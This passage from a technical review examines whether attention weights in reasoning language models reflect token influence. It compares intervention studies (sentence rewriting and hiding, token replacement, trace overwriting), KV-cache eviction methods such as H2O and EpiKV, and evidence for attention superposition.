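A reasoning model has hundreds of heads and writes thousands of tokens, whereas the networks studied in 2019 had one attention layer and made one prediction. There are therefore more ways for a heavily weighted token to have little influence in a reasoning model.

A large attention weight adds little to a head's output if the token's value vector is short, as with attention sinks. Multiplying the weight by the vector's length could correct for this, and LongFlow, a method for deleting tokens from the KV cache, does so. Kolawole and Smith tested it on MATH500 with 1,024 tokens in the cache. The reasoning version of Llama scored 62.4 per cent with LongFlow and 66.7 per cent with H2O, which adds up attention weights and ignores the values. The two methods also protect different tokens, so value length may not explain the difference. But when Kolawole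 and Smith made their own method protect tokens with large value vectors, its accuracy did not change.

One reason may be that a vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. If a head gives 0.5 of its weight to each of two tokens with values (10, 1) and (−10, 1), each token contributes a vector of length about 5. The sum is only (0, 1), because the first components cancel.

A position also comes to hold information from other positions. Suppose that in the sentence "So x = 12.", the full stop attends to "12" with a weight of 0.6 in an early layer. A later head then places a weight of 0.9 on the full stop and 0.05 on "12" itself, but the path to "12" through the full stop has a strength of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This product is only a rough guide because it ignores the value vectors. A list of the later head's top tokens would show the full stop, although the head may be reading the value of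 x.

Jain and Wallace found signs of this effect when they replaced the encoder with one that processes each word separately, so that each vector contained information about only its own word. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on a set of questions that each need two facts from a short story.

Mixing also makes cross-head overlap harder to interpret. If one head attends to "12" and another to the full stop, they count as disagreeing even if both retrieve the same number. Two heads that attend to the full stop count as agreeing even if one retrieves the number and the other retrieves the fact that a step has ended.

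Later layers may ignore or cancel a head's output. If a head adds 2.0 to an answer's score and a later layer subtracts 1.8, the head's net effect is 0.2, however strong its attention. Rivière and Trott's ablations are consistent with this, since the damage in their larger model had disappeared by the last layer. Later layers can also amplify a difference. *IndexCache* uses this to explain why near-identical outputs in one layer were a poor guide to which layers could share tokens.

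Measuring attention alone cannot close these gaps. Researchers have to change something in a trace and compare the effect with what they would predict from the weights.

### Rewriting or hiding a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues made this comparison for the sentences that receiver heads favour. To measure a sentence's effect, they had the model continue the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, keeping the second kind only when the replacement had a different meaning. The effect on a later sentence is then

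effect = P(later sentence appears | original kept) − P(later sentence appears | original replaced)

In a problem about the page numbers of a 488-page book, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would next go through its steps again. An earlier sentence, which added up all the fours, lowered the probability of a later check by 0.22.

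For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the size of these effects on sentences more than four places later. They compared this average with the attention the sentence received from the top 64 receiver heads. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30) and was positive in 18 of 20 traces. The relationship is therefore real but weak, since attention accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the sentences' ranks (the square of the correlation).

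They also hid sentences from the model by leaving the text unchanged but preventing every head in every layer from attending to the hidden sentence from later positions. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's predictions for each later token. The correlation between this change and receiver-head attention was 0.19. This test is more direct because it blocks the attention that the weights describe, but it blocks all 1,920 heads, while the attention score comes from only 64 of them.

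These low figures alone do not show that attention is a poor measure, because the two interventions hardly agree with each other. The effects of hiding and rewriting sentences had a correlation of 0.20 across sentence pairs, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Some disagreement is expected. When a model writes "Let me convert this to decimal" and then does so, replacing the first sentence may change the reasoning that follows, but hiding it later may change little because the conversion is already written out.

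Both interventions also have weaknesses. A hundred continuations give a noisy estimate, and noise lowers any correlation. Hiding a sentence puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. A sentence's position could also distort the comparison with attention, since it biases receiver-head scores and may affect how much text the sentence can influence. Comparing only sentences from the same part of a trace would reduce that problem.

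### Replacing a single token

Li and colleagues tested tokens with high and low future attention influence (FAI), the average attention a token receives from later positions. In 70 GSM8K solutions, they replaced each chosen token with one of the model's other likely tokens and let the model continue. They measured the similarity between the new and old continuations as the number of content words found in both divided by the number found in either. Similarity averaged 0.534 after changes to high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-FAI tokens. The high-FAI change had the larger effect in 87 per cent of trials.

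The average difference is modest. For two continuations with the same number of distinct content words, these figures correspond to sharing about 70 and 77 per cent of those words.

Li and colleagues do not report matching the two groups for position or uncertainty, and either could matter. A change near the start of a solution leaves more text that can diverge. Where the model is uncertain, several continuations are plausible, and choosing a different one may well lead to a different solution. High-FAI tokens probably occur more often at such points, because about half of FAI peaks come at or just after a WAAD peak, where the model is less certain than usual.

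In their examples, the groups also differ in whether the replacement word changes the meaning. In a problem about the cost of yogurt, the solution begins by restating the question, "how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days". The word "much" has high FAI. Replacing it with "long" made the model work out how many days $50 of yogurt would last, and the similarity fell to 0.255. The word "over" has low FAI, and replacing it with "in" changed nothing else. Since "how long" changes the question and "in 30 days" does not, any model that relied on the text would respond differently to the two replacements, whatever its attention weights.

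A fairer test would pair each high-FAI token with a nearby low-FAI token at which the model was equally uncertain, and choose replacements that change the meaning by a similar amount. Even then, the test would show only that heavily attended tokens matter, not that their effect passes through the heads that attend to them.

Training experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that FAI is more than a proxy for uncertainty, because giving extra credit to high-FAI tokens helped more than giving it to uncertain ones. FAI also did better than a gradient-based measure. With the 8B model, average mathematics accuracy was 42.1 per cent when tokens were chosen by FAI, 40.0 per cent when they were chosen by gradient, and 39.4 per cent with ordinary training. Jain and Wallace used gradients as one standard for judging attention, though they warned against treating them as the truth.

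### Overwriting part of the trace

In *EpiKV*, Kolawole and Smith counted a stretch of reasoning as important if overwriting it changed the model's answer. They took traces that had led to correct answers, replaced 32 tokens at a time with filler, and had the model answer again from the end of the altered reasoning. In a trace about the number of divisors of 196, only 3 of 62 stretches were important, one containing the plan and two containing the conclusion. The factorisation of 196 was not important by this measure, presumably because the model could recover the answer from the surrounding text.

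They compared this with several signals from inside the model. One was cumulative attention, the total a token has received so far. Another was hidden-state change, the distance between the residual stream at one token and at the token before it:

g(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t − 1)‖

These are the rank correlations with importance for the reasoning version of Llama:

| Signal | MATH500 | AIME-24 |
|---|---|---|
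| Cumulative attention | 0.050 | −0.011 |
| Spread of attention (entropy) | 0.176 | −0.139 |
| Hidden-state change, layer 10 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Hidden-state change, layer 21 | −0.109 | −0.227 |
| Variance of the numbers in the key | 0.214 | −0.022 |
| *Standard error* | *0.113* | *0.354* |

Kolawole and Smith conclude that cumulative attention tracks importance more weakly than hidden-state change does. The differences are in that direction, but on MATH500 the gap between cumulative attention and hidden-state change in layer 10 is 0.091, less than one standard error. The AIME figures rest on the equivalent of only eight independent traces. Both signals come from the same traces, so a paired comparison might be more precise. On MATH500, the spread of attention did slightly better than hidden-state change in layer 10, so attention weights in general are not clearly the worse source.

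The importance labels are also uncertain. The usual filler was an end-of-text marker, and about a third of the changed answers came from the marker rather than from the lost content. With random tokens as filler, the average correlation for hidden-state change in layers 7 to 13 fell from 0.077 to 0.019.

Kolawole and Smith's experiments with small caches suggest that the timing of attention matters more. With a 512-token cache, the Llama model scored 56.6 per cent on MATH500 when H2O kept tokens by cumulative attention, and 57.8 when a reduced version of EpiKV, without recent queries, ranked them by hidden-state change. It scored 64.8 with RaaS, which keeps the tokens that most recently received substantial attention, and 66.5 with the full version of EpiKV, which ranks tokens mainly by the attention they receive from the last eight queries. With the full cache, it scored 69.9.

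Using recent queries helped mainly by reducing the number of answers that ran to the length limit. With 1,024 tokens in the cache, adding recent queries and filling the cache completely cut that number from 122 to 91 out of 495, while the number that finished with a wrong answer fell only from 60 to 56. Current attention therefore seems to help predict what the model needs next, even though attention summed over the past is a poor guide to what mattered. H2O's low score may also have another cause. All three methods always keep the most recent tokens, but RaaS and EpiKV also keep the whole question, while H2O is guaranteed to keep only the question's first four tokens.

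### Is a head the right unit?

Pooling attention over many heads could hide a few heads whose weights are good evidence of influence. Li and colleagues found that the choice of heads mattered in training. The 4B model averaged 38.2 per cent when they computed FAI from the heads that attend furthest back, but 36.7 per cent when they used all heads, slightly below the 37.1 per cent from ordinary training.

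Choosing better heads would not help if the model's functions do not correspond to individual heads. A model may need far more attention behaviours than it has heads. It could then build each behaviour from several heads and use each head in many behaviours, which researchers call attention superposition.

A combination can do things that no single head can. Let head A give 0.6 of its weight to the current token and 0.4 to the previous one, while head B gives 0.2 and 0.8. If later layers use the difference between the two heads' outputs, and both heads carry the same kind of information, the effective weights are

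current token: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

previous token: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

Together, the two heads compare the two tokens, although neither does so alone and no head can have a negative attention weight. Jermyn and colleagues often found such units, with positive weight on the current token and negative weight on the previous one, but they don't know what the units are for.

The units are the learned features described earlier, each with its own mixture of a layer's heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the approximation needed far more active features, which is the main evidence for superposition.

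Heads that duplicate each other's work could also produce this result. If two heads do exactly the same job, an approximation that allows only one head per feature needs two features where a mixture needs one, so the number of active features doubles even though each head does the whole job. The comparison is good evidence that individual heads are not the units that require the fewest features, but it does not show whether heads share a job or duplicate it. Ablation could help, because removing a head should do little harm if another head duplicates it, but should disrupt the job if the heads share it.

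The same question arises between layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with separate sets for each layer. The joint set needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy. They take this as significant evidence that models represent information across layers. But the saving could also come from duplicate features. If both layers contained the same 50 active features, separate sets would need 100 in total and a joint set would need 50. Some duplication is likely, because they chose these layers for their clear induction heads.

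The features also suggest that one head can serve several functions. Many induction features used nearly the same mixture of heads, so they attended to the same tokens but moved different information. Other groups of features with similar mixtures dealt with a word's position in its sentence or with punctuation that separates items. The groups varied smoothly in size, which suggests no sharp division between attention behaviours that move one narrow piece of information and those that move many.

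Heads in a reasoning model may have similar top-k sets because they are parts of one function. Counting them as separate heads that agree would then overstate the agreement. Heads with different top-k sets may also be parts of one function, such as a pair that compares two tokens. The features could settle which heads share a function in a given model, but Jermyn and colleagues did not study long reasoning traces.

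Their features also inherit the attention patterns of the original heads, so they can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a head may attend to option C just before the model answers "C". The weight reflects that choice but doesn't show what determined it, which is whatever made the query match that option's key.

To study that step, Jermyn and colleagues tried to split queries and keys into matching pairs of features, where each pair adds to the attention score when both features are present. The simplest version could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. It relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, however many others were available. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as those that match surnames or words for directions. The researchers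 say the biggest remaining question is why models attend where they do.
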